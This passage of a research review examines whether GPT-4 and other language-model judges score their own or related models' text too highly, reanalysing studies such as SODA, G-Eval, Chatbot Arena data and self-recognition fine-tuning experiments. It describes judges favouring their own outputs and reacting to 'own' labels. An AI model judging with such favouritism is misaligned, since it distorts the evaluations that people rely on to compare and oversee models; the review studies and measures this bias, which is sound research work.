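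The order of the replies is also a problem, because the paper does not mention swapping them or randomising which came first. Suppose that GPT-4 picked the first reply regardless of content in 20% of pairs and chose COSMO in 55% of the rest. COSMO's share would be 64% if its reply always came first, 44% if it always came second, and 54% if the order was random. An order effect of this size would be much larger than the 3-point gap and could hide a real source preference. Running each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did, would have dealt with this.

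The human-written replies may also have been easy to beat. Kim and colleagues note that dialogues from language-learning sites and textbooks may lack complex language. Replies from people talking freely might do better against COSMO's, with either judge.

### The experiment with news summaries

Kim and colleagues cite evidence about summaries rather than dialogue. It comes from a short test by Liu and colleagues of whether G-Eval prefers text from language models. They first posted their paper on 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release. For the test, they used summaries and human verdicts that another team had already collected.

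Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, paid six freelance writers $4 per article to summarise 100 news articles in about 50 words each, with three writers assigned to each article. The researchers also had a GPT model summarise the articles. It kept exceeding the word limit, so they asked for 25 words and got about 50. In the pairs they compared, the writers' summaries averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0.

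Six annotators, one of whom had also written summaries, each compared the same 100 pairs without knowing which summary was the model's. They could call the two equally good. Overall, they liked the writers' and the model's summaries equally, but they hardly agreed on individual pairs (alpha 0.07). They agreed more when they judged only which summary contained more facts (alpha 0.32). Each annotator leaned fairly steadily towards the writers or the model, so Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to taste in style.

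Liu and colleagues sorted the pairs into three groups: those where people preferred the writer's summary, those where they preferred GPT-3.5's, and ties. They scored every summary separately with G-Eval, using GPT-4 and the probability-weighted score. The GPT-3.5 summaries had the higher average score in all three groups.

Their description of the result seems contradictory. They write that GPT-4 gave human-written summaries higher scores when people also preferred them, but also that it always scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher. Both can be true, because the first statement compares human-written summaries across two groups, while the second compares them with GPT-3.5's within each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human-written summaries averaged 3.90 where people preferred them and 3.80 where people preferred GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5's averaged 3.95 in both groups. GPT-4's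 scores for the human-written summaries would then follow human preference, even though GPT-3.5's summaries scored higher in both groups.

So GPT-4's scores reflected some of what people valued, but also gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage. In the group where people also preferred GPT-3.5's summaries, GPT-4's higher scores for them are not a sign of bias. The ties are the most useful group because people considered the quality equal, so consistently higher scores for one source fit the definition of source preference.

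The advantage was small. Liu and colleagues plot the averages in a bar chart whose axis runs from 3.75 to 4, so no gap can exceed a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. They don't report the number of pairs in each group or a significance test.

### What could explain GPT-3.5's higher scores

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons: good summaries are hard to tell apart, as the alpha of 0.07 indicates, and the model may apply the same criteria for quality when it writes as when it judges. The difficulty of the task explains why GPT-4 would often disagree with people, but random disagreement should favour the human writers as often as GPT-3.5. Shared criteria would explain why the disagreement favours GPT-3.5, but the researchers did not test for them.

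The low agreement weakens their evidence in another way. If six people disagree about nearly every pair, the group a pair ends up in depends heavily on chance. The three groups may then contain much the same mix of pairs, so GPT-4 favouring GPT-3.5 in all three would count as only one finding. That finding is still some evidence, because across 600 judgments people had no overall preference between the writers and the model, whereas GPT-4 preferred the model.

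It matters which quality GPT-4 was scoring, and Liu and colleagues do not specify it for this test. When Zhang and colleagues had other workers rate summaries from 1 to 5, the model's summaries averaged 4.40 for relevance and the writers' averaged 4.26. For coherence, the model's averaged 4.26 and the writers' 4.39. The model's summaries in this comparison were written with a slightly different prompt. The gaps in these human ratings are about the size of GPT-4's, so if GPT-4 was scoring relevance, its scores may only reflect a preference that people share.

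The model also copied much more from the articles than the writers did, in passages averaging 12.1 words rather than 2.07. G-Eval's steps for coherence include checking the summary against the article, which could favour wording close to the original, whoever wrote it. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed summaries by people who copied as freely as the model did. A reply in casual conversation has no article to copy from, so such a preference would not help COSMO.

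Liu and colleagues say text-davinci-003 wrote the summaries, but Zhang and colleagues list the model as "InstructGPT davinci v2", which is more likely to be text-davinci-002. If so, the same model wrote both the summaries and the SODA conversations, which makes the result somewhat more relevant to COSMO.

### GPT-4's later scores for SODA conversations

Two later studies had GPT-4 score conversations from SODA. They show whether GPT-4 notices GPT-3.5's mistakes, but neither included human-written dialogue, so they cannot distinguish a preference for GPT-written text from general leniency.

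*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) reports ratings of 100 SODA dialogues by three experts and by GPT-4, which was given the same guidelines. The experts judged 12 dialogues incoherent. GPT-4 caught only 2 of these and wrongly flagged 4 others. In one dialogue that it missed, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then says that they and their partner won't be in different countries. The experts gave this dialogue 2 out of 5 overall, and GPT-4 gave it 5. GPT-4's overall scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.38 with the experts'.

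GPT-4 was too harsh at times as well. It marked down a conversation in which someone wanted to patent a catalytic converter they had invented, because catalytic converters already exist. Nor did a judge from another company do better overall. Meta's Llama-3-70B was somewhat better than GPT-4 on coherence with the same prompt, but its overall scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the experts'. If family preference were the main reason GPT-4 missed errors, an unrelated judge of similar ability should have agreed with the experts more. (Llama-3-70B may simply have been the weaker judge.)

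In *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), the same three researchers got better results when GPT-4 assessed one reply at a time and listed any faults before giving a score. It assessed more than 120,000 replies from 10,000 SODA dialogues this way. Annotators who checked a sample accepted 86% of its findings about faults. On 100 replies, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.73 with the average score from five human raters, about the same as a single annotator's scores did.

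The annotators then saw GPT-4's list of faults, though not its score, and could change their ratings. Most changes lowered the ratings and brought them closer to GPT-4's. So on at least some replies, GPT-4 had rated GPT-3.5's text lower than the annotators first did. The list may have influenced the annotators too much, but GPT-4 would not have produced it if it routinely overlooked faults in a related model's text.

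GPT-4 also flagged 6.5% of the replies as unengaging, mostly because they were unhelpful or vague, such as "ok" or "sure". Mendonça and colleagues concede that people might find some of these acceptable. People often give such replies, so a judge that penalises them could mark down human conversation for its brevity, and the result would look like a preference for GPT text.

### Applying the summary result to dialogue

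The SODA paper warns that GPT-4 has a general tendency to favour GPT text, which is a stronger claim than its source supports. Liu and colleagues wrote that G-Eval "may have a bias" towards model-written summaries, called their work a preliminary study and asked for more research. They did test G-Eval on dialogue, but only for its correlation with human ratings. The citation therefore supports a narrower claim, that in one small test GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's news summaries slightly higher than human ones that people liked equally well, and that it might do something similar with dialogue.

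The warning was still a sensible precaution. COSMO was trained on dialogue from GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 comes from the same company and probably learned from similar data. If GPT-4 does favour text from related models, COSMO is the kind of model that would benefit. With 200 examples, Kim and colleagues could not have ruled out a modest bias, and because COSMO scored only 52% against human writing, a bias of 3 points could have changed which came out ahead.

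The SODA paper handles its GPT-4 scores well. It puts them in an appendix, notes that they may be biased in favour of its own model, and gives priority to the human results. Little in the paper depends on GPT-4, since human judges preferred COSMO in all seven match-ups. However, the paper is poor evidence that GPT-4 prefers GPT dialogue to human dialogue, because its warning is about summaries, and in the table above that warning GPT-4 favoured COSMO slightly less than human judges did.

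## Measuring a judge's preference for its own model's text

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues set out to measure whether GPT-4 favours its own text. Researchers who have tried all face the same difficulty, which is that a judge may pick its own text because that text is better. GPT-4 was one of the strongest chatbots of 2023, so a fair judge would often have picked its answers too.

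When a judge chooses its own text, the choice is justified if that text is better and harmful if the rival's is better. Many papers call both "self-preference", but so far we have used the term only for the extra credit a judge gives its own text at equal quality. Even a harmful choice doesn't prove self-preference in this stricter sense, because the judge may have made the same mistake about anyone's text. A good measurement therefore has to rule out both better quality and general error as explanations for the choice.

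### Win rates compared with human votes

The simplest check compares a judge's verdicts with people's. Zheng and colleagues did this for six chatbots, calculating each one's win rate under human voters and under several model judges, excluding ties. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured itself by 25%. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The texts were dialogues between a user and an assistant on subjects such as maths, coding and writing, and were mostly not social. Every rival answer came from another model, not a person.

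Human votes control for quality only if voters identify the better answer as reliably as the judge does. Suppose that GPT-4's answers are better than their rivals in 80% of pairs. A fair judge that always picks the better answer gives GPT-4 a win rate of 80%. If voters choose at random in a third of the pairs and pick the better answer in the rest, they give it 70%. The judge's figure is then 10 points higher even though the judge doesn't favour GPT-4's text.

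Zheng and colleagues did not settle whether judges favour their own models' text. Their data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would need GPT-4's answers rewritten in another model's style, and the researchers saw no easy way to do this without changing the answers' quality.

### Generated text against human writing

The SODA paper's warning was about human writing, which Zheng and colleagues did not include. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) included it in *AI–AI bias*, but not as dialogue. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people, and had five language models write their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For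 the abstracts, the models read the rest of the paper and had to keep to about the length of the original. For the films, the models got only the title and year.

The same five models then saw the human-written and generated texts side by side, in both orders, and had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review, or a film to buy. Research assistants made the same choices without knowing which text was generated. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the generated text.

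| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Careless raters can't explain the gap for products, because people clearly preferred the human-written descriptions. For abstracts and films, people, like the models, leaned towards GPT-4's text, so the models' preference may be partly justified. The human control used only 13 human assistants, with six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary.

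The chooser in these figures is labelled only as "LLM", so 89% may not be GPT-4's own rate. The earlier version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives separate rates for each chooser, for an older set of models. It also uses two prompts for the product descriptions, because the first produced rather overstated ones. The next table compares GPT-4's choices with those of GPT-3.5, people, and five models from other companies (two Llamas, two Qwens and a Mixtral). The averages for the five are calculated from the published rates and leave out a very small Qwen model that chose almost at random.

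| Text by GPT-4 | Chosen by GPT-4 | Chosen by GPT-3.5 | Chosen by five unrelated models (average) | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, first prompt | 88% | 89% | 87% | 30% |
| Products, second prompt | 87% | 90% | 86% | not tested |
| Paper abstracts | 77% | 70% | 77% | 65% |

(The published human rates are 28% and 60%. They count "no preference" as a failure to choose GPT-4's text, an answer that the models could not give. The table leaves those cases out.)

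GPT-4 chose GPT-4's text far more often than people did, but no more often than unrelated models did. In these data, GPT-4 has a strong source preference for at least some machine-written text, but no visible self-preference. Distinguishing the two required comparing GPT-4's choices with those of other companies' models as well as those of human raters.

Order effects may hide part of the preference. In the 2025 data, GPT-4 picked whichever film came first 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring either side, but the bias still pulls the measured preference towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item in 80% of cases, whatever its source, and picks the generated text in nine out of ten of the rest. Across both orders, it would pick the generated text 58% of the time.

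### The same comparison for all five models

The 2025 experiment used the same five models as writers and choosers, giving a grid of 25 combinations for each of three kinds of item. In the five diagonal cells of each grid, a model judges its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three grids from the published records, with 21,828 valid choices, to see whether the diagonal cells differ from the rest.

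The calculation first adjusts for how often each writer's text is chosen overall and how often each chooser picks generated text. In a complete grid, the own-model premium is then the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other 20. For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, so the premium was 1.3 percentage points. It was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for films, the noisiest of the three sets.

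Across all three grids, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% range from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin reassigned the choosers' labels in all 120 possible ways, so that most models no longer matched their own text. Seventeen of these arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.14), so the observed premium could easily be due to chance. A true premium of 5 points would have been significant 97% of the time, but the data can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points. The result is also an average over five models, which could hide a premium for GPT-4 alone.

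There was also no sign that judges favoured text from models in their own family. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected from the grid as a whole, but a single pair of related models is weak evidence. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

Another experiment gave a different result. Tan and colleagues (2024) had four models, including GPT-4, answer questions using two passages, one retrieved from documents and one written by a model. From their results, Żatuchin calculated an own-model premium of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model wrote from memory repeats the answer that model would give without any passage, so the model could favour the passage simply because the two agree. In Laurito and colleagues' product test, both texts describe the same item from the same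 facts.

It is unclear how much of this applies to conversation. If GPT-4 favoured all generated text as strongly as generated product descriptions, it should have chosen COSMO's replies over human-written ones far more often than it did. But COSMO is not a GPT model, and a one-line reply leaves less room for a recognisable style than a full description.

### Agreement when people preferred the other reply

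*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) examines individual verdicts instead of overall win rates. It uses data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. The texts are conversations with an assistant, and the two replies always come from different models. Eight of these models also served as judges, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

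Their metric asks whether the judge agrees with people equally often in both directions:

bias = P(judge picks its own reply, when people preferred it) − P(judge picks the rival's reply, when people preferred that)

Suppose people preferred the judge's reply in 60 pairs and the judge agreed in 54 of them, a rate of 0.9. People preferred the rival's reply in 40 pairs and the judge agreed in 24, a rate of 0.6. The bias is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A value of 0 means that the judge agrees with people at the same rate whether they preferred its reply or the rival's.

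GPT-4 had the highest value of the eight judges, 0.520, from these counts:

| | GPT-4 picked its own reply | GPT-4 picked the rival's | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's reply | 1,852 | 108 | 0.945 |
| People preferred the rival's reply | 160 | 118 | 0.425 |

In one of the 160 disagreements, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, and the voter preferred that answer. GPT-4's answer began with an explanation that it could not see the objects around the user. When GPT-4 judged the two answers, it preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues link the bias to GPT-4's familiarity with its own kind of text, although they could not measure that familiarity for GPT-4 itself.

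GPT-4 picked its own reply in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), while people picked GPT-4's reply in 1,960 (87.6%). The difference in win rates is 2.3 points, much smaller than the value of 0.520 from the same counts suggests.

The metric is so much higher because GPT-4 usually won. When one model is better in nearly every pair, few votes go against it, and many of those are mistakes that a fair judge will disagree with. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the judge's model writes the better reply in 900. Voters and the judge each identify the better reply 90% of the time, whoever wrote it, and their errors are independent.

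| | Judge picks its own reply | Judge picks the rival's | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred the judge's reply | 730 | 90 | 0.89 |
| People preferred the rival's reply | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |

This judge has no self-preference, because it picks its own reply exactly as often as people do, in 820 pairs. The metric still gives it a bias of 0.39. The same arithmetic gives a negative value for a judge whose replies usually lose, and three of the small open models in the study had negative values.

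GPT-4's real counts also fit this explanation. Even with no favouritism, the counts would be exactly as observed if GPT-4's replies were better in about 94% of the pairs, voters erred in about 8% and GPT-4 erred in about 5%. This doesn't prove GPT-4 was fair, because the calculation has enough adjustable numbers to fit almost any such table, and in practice voters and judges tend to err on the same close pairs. But it does mean that 0.520 doesn't measure how much GPT-4 favoured its own replies. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a better standard of quality than a single vote.

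### Questions with known answers

Maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks provide such a standard. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven rival models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. No GPT model was a judge, and none of the text was dialogue.

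The useful cases are those where exactly one of the two answers is correct. When the judge picks its own answer in these cases, the choice is justified if that answer is correct and harmful if the rival's is. The table gives results for five of the judges on 500 maths problems, averaged over the rivals.

| Judge | Picked its own answer (all problems) | Share of those picks that were justified, when one answer was correct | Picked its own answer when only the rival's was correct |
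|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

In the last row, Qwen2.5-72B's answer was correct in 97% of the cases where it preferred itself, yet it also preferred itself in 86% of the cases where its answer was wrong. Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's in 100 pairs, and exactly one answer in each pair is correct. The judge's answer is correct in 93 pairs, and it picks that answer in 90 of them. The rival's answer is correct in the other 7, but the judge still picks its own in 6. Then 90 of its 96 verdicts in its own favour are justified (94%), and its harmful rate is 6 out of 7 (86%).

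Chen and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems picked their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three kinds of task, and that most of this preference was justified. So a strong model's high win rate under its own judgment is weak evidence of bias. Stronger models also tended to have higher harmful rates, most clearly on the maths and multiple-choice questions, though Llama-3.3-70B was an exception.

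The harmful rate depended heavily on the rival. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer over GPT-4o's correct one 21% of the time. Against the other six rivals, the figure ranged from 54% to 100%. Perhaps GPT-4o explained its correct answers more convincingly. If so, the judge reached many of its harmful verdicts against weaker rivals because it failed to recognise a correct answer, and it might have reached them no matter who wrote the wrong one.

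A model that gets a problem wrong will often also judge its wrong answer to be correct. It might accept the same mistake just as easily in another model's work. Chen and colleagues did not test this, so their harmful rate combines self-preference with ordinary error.

### Another model's wrong answer as a baseline

The missing test starts with a question that the judge got wrong and measures how likely the judge is to pick its own wrong answer over a better one. It then repeats the comparison with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's. If the judge has a 50% chance of picking its own wrong answer and a 44% chance of picking the other model's, 6 percentage points are self-preference and the remaining 44 are error.

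Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, including Chen and colleagues', across nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would report. In about half of the tests, the remaining self-preference was no longer statistically significant. The texts included maths, code, translations, news summaries and answers to instructions, but no social dialogue, and the competing texts came from other models.

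| Judge | Task | Chance of picking its own inferior text | Excess over another model's inferior text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4 | XSum news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail news summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
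| Qwen2.5-72B | multiple choice | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

Some self-preference clearly remains, mainly in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess on maths comes from only 20 problems, but it has a similar excess over 50 multiple-choice questions.

No self-preference remains for GPT-4. Its figures are, oddly, strongly negative. They imply that GPT-4 gave other models' inferior summaries a 67% to 70% chance of winning, well above the chance it gave its own inferior summaries. One possible reason is that the substitutes were better than the summaries they replaced. A summary counted as inferior if GPT-5, standing in for human raters, judged the rival's to be better, but two summaries can lose to the same rival by very different margins. This is less of a problem in maths, where both answers are definitely wrong. The GPT-4 results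 also come from only 59 and 104 summaries. They are good evidence against a large self-preference in this task, but not evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

The choice of GPT-5 also matters because it comes from the same company as GPT-4. If both models favour certain summaries, GPT-5 will tend to rate those summaries as better, which excludes them from the set of inferior texts. That could remove some of the cases in which GPT-4's preference for its own writing was most obvious.

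Roytburg and colleagues also re-examined Chen and colleagues' recommendation that the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. In the original experiment, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on maths from 57% to 19%. The effect was inconsistent when measured against the new baseline, and Qwen models sometimes favoured themselves more after reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help mostly by making the judge more accurate.

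The baseline measures self-preference in the narrowest sense. Because every substitute came from a language model, the subtraction removes any general preference for machine-written text. It also removes some of any preference for the judge's model family when the substitute comes from a related model. Finding no self-preference here is therefore compatible with the wide gap between models and people that Laurito and colleagues found. It also has little bearing on the SODA paper's warning, which concerns GPT-4 comparing human writing with text from a related model.

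### Estimating self-preference and family preference together

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) use regression to separate several influences on a score. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models rated the answers as judges. The prompts were questions for an assistant and articles to summarise, some from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The data included no social dialogue and no human-written answers to compare with the models'.

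The equation is a fuller version of the one given earlier for a judge's score:

judge's score = constant + leniency + slope × human score + self-preference (own text only) + family preference (relatives' text only) + adjustment for the quality rated + noise

The slope allows for judges with a compressed scale, which made the SOTOPIA averages hard to interpret. In the researchers' illustration, a judge has a slope of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

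The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. With human scores as the control, this is direct evidence that GPT judges favour models from their own family.

Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The self-preference estimates were small, around 0.02, but an effect of that size could still change the order of two strong models whose scores differ by about as much.

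Noise in the human scores may account for part of these estimates. The annotators agreed only modestly (an average alpha of 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time). Noise in a quality measure makes a regression underestimate the effect of quality, so it doesn't fully correct for differences in quality. The remaining differences then appear as self-preference in strong models and self-criticism in weak ones. The positive estimate for GPT-4o and the negative one for Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, but other results, such as GPT-3.5's, fit it less well.

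Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings could inflate their estimates. They checked their results by replacing the human scores with the average score from judges outside the model family being tested, controlling for length, and removing the two weakest models. The main results held each time, although removing the weakest models slightly reduced the self-preference.

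*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested family preference alone, in a larger pairwise test where no judge scored its own text. It used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), 194 prompts from assistant benchmarks, and 9,312 judgments. Again, all the judged text came from models, and none of the judges was a GPT model.

Their results show why it is better to measure a judge's bias by comparing its scores with other judges' scores for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available credit, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other three gave them 42.1%. Both families therefore received 7.6 points more from their own judge than from the others. Comparing one judge's scores across families instead suggests a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge, which gave the other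 families' answers 46.0% on average, and almost none for the Yi judge, which gave them 50.1%. This second comparison mixes bias with answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

By this measure, all four families favoured their own answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. As a further check on quality, two NLP researchers compared some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Adding their verdicts to the analysis did not reduce this preference, though the two had agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

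Self-preference is less uniform. Żatuchin's review of the recent literature cites Yang and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. The review also cites a medical study by Philipp and colleagues (2026), in which GPT judges favoured related GPT models by 6.6 points relative to physicians' ratings. If these results hold for GPT-4, it may favour related models more reliably than it favours itself. COSMO, which was distilled from a GPT model, is more distantly related to GPT-4 than the models in these tests.

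Newer models still show family preference. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether models' responses were acceptable. In a regression that adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's overall failure rate, judges were modestly less likely to reject responses from their own family. Because the regression compares the judges only with one another, not with human ratings, it can't show whether they were too lenient with their own family or too strict with the rest.

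## Why a judge might prefer GPT text

Researchers have proposed four reasons why GPT-4 might score GPT text too highly. GPT-4 might recognise its own writing and favour it. It might favour text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it. Training might have given it the same standard for a good reply as the model that wrote the text. Or it might reward surface features common in GPT text, such as greater length.

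The four possible causes would benefit different texts. Recognition would raise the scores of GPT-4's own replies but not COSMO's. A preference for predictable text would favour any fluent language model over human writers. A shared idea of quality would benefit models with similar training, and a preference for long replies would benefit any long reply, including one written by a person.

### GPT-4's ability to recognise its own summaries

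Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested recognition on news summaries. They took 1,000 articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model also summarised the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail.

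The researchers showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model. In one test the model had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the summary it preferred. They recorded the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. A score of 0.5 means chance-level recognition in the first test and no preference in the second.

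GPT-4's recognition scores were 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail, and its preference scores were 0.705 and 0.912. The other two models scored much closer to 0.5 on both recognition and preference. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human-written ones.

GPT-4 did much worse when it was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it. The average probability it gave for being the author was 3.9% for its own summaries, 1.3% for human-written ones and 19.5% for Llama 2's. If this carries over to dialogue, GPT-4 had little chance of recognising its own text in SOTOPIA, where it scored dialogues one at a time. Pairwise recognition is not reliable either. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-4 picked out its own ten-sentence fables less than half the time.

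In the published version of their paper, Panickssery and colleagues added a check on quality. Twenty annotators compared the models' summaries and preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's in 57% of cases and to Llama 2's in 63%. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was out of proportion to these differences. But the annotators did not compare any model's summaries with the human-written ones, which is the comparison where all three models showed the strongest self-preference and the one the SODA paper warns about.

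### Training a judge to recognise itself

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not GPT-4. They trained each model to pick out its own summaries using 500 articles from one dataset, then tested it on that dataset's other 500 articles and on the other dataset. As controls, they trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. The table shows the main results for GPT-3.5.

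| Training given to GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Longer summary, on CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| More vowels, on CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| More readable summary, on CNN | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

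Preference rose with recognition, even on the dataset that the model had not trained on. The link was looser for Llama 2, whose two scores were up to 0.16 apart after recognition training. (The paper reports that this training gave both models an accuracy above 90%, but Llama 2's highest recognition score after it was 0.799.)

Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether the training had made the models write better summaries, which would justify the models' preference for their own. It had not, since judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, giving the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 0.46.

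The control tasks were meant to show that fine-tuning in general does not distort the result. All the fine-tuned models, including the controls, fell on the same line relating recognition to preference, which the researchers count in favour of their hypothesis. But a model could also fall on that line by answering both questions using something other than authorship, such as length. After training only on length, GPT-3.5 had a recognition score of 0.169 and a preference score of 0.188 on CNN/DailyMail, probably because it kept picking the longer summary for both questions and its own summaries were usually shorter.

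The same could have happened after recognition training. The two questions share most of their wording, and both ask for the answer "1" or "2". A model trained to pick its own summary when asked which one it wrote may also pick it when asked which one it prefers. Its scores on the two questions would then be almost equal, as they are in the table. GPT-4 had no such training, and its two scores on CNN/DailyMail differ by 0.165.

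Some evidence comes from GPT-3.5 before it was fine-tuned. In individual pairs, it tended to prefer its own summary more when it was more confident of having written it (Kendall's tau of 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail). Fine-tuning can't explain this link, but a third factor, such as a familiar style, could produce both the confidence and the preference. Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the hypothesis that self-recognition causes self-preference, without fully validating it.

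### Changing the label instead of the text

Another way to test recognition is to tell the judge who wrote each text, sometimes falsely. Panickssery and colleagues did this by adding a source's name after each summary. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference score for its own summary was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly preferred whichever summary carried its name. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels only lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.89. GPT-3.5's preference also reversed on XSUM, from 0.61 to 0.46, but Llama 2's did not change.

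GPT-4's score on XSUM was 0.705 without labels, and correct labels raised it by only about 0.03. If recognition were the main cause of GPT-4's preference, the increase should have been much larger, because GPT-4 often failed to recognise its own summaries without labels. Swapping the labels had a much larger effect, but it also attached a strong model's name to the rival summary, so GPT-4 may have been responding to a model's reputation.

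In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided both model names and differences in writing style. They gave ten current models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model chose 20 sentences that would work well together, and did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The models had written none of the text, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

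Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this came from differences in the quality of the selections and from two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With those judges removed and quality controlled for, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.06. Individual judges still varied a good deal in both directions.

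The researchers then paired selections of similar quality and described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whoever had really made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For GPT-5.5, the whole effect came from lower scores for selections labelled as another model's.

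Labels can therefore shift a judge's scores, but this doesn't explain a bias in tests without labels. In the SODA comparison, GPT-4 was given two numbered replies with no information about who wrote them. Recognition could have affected its choice only if it inferred the author from the text.

### Recognition from the text alone

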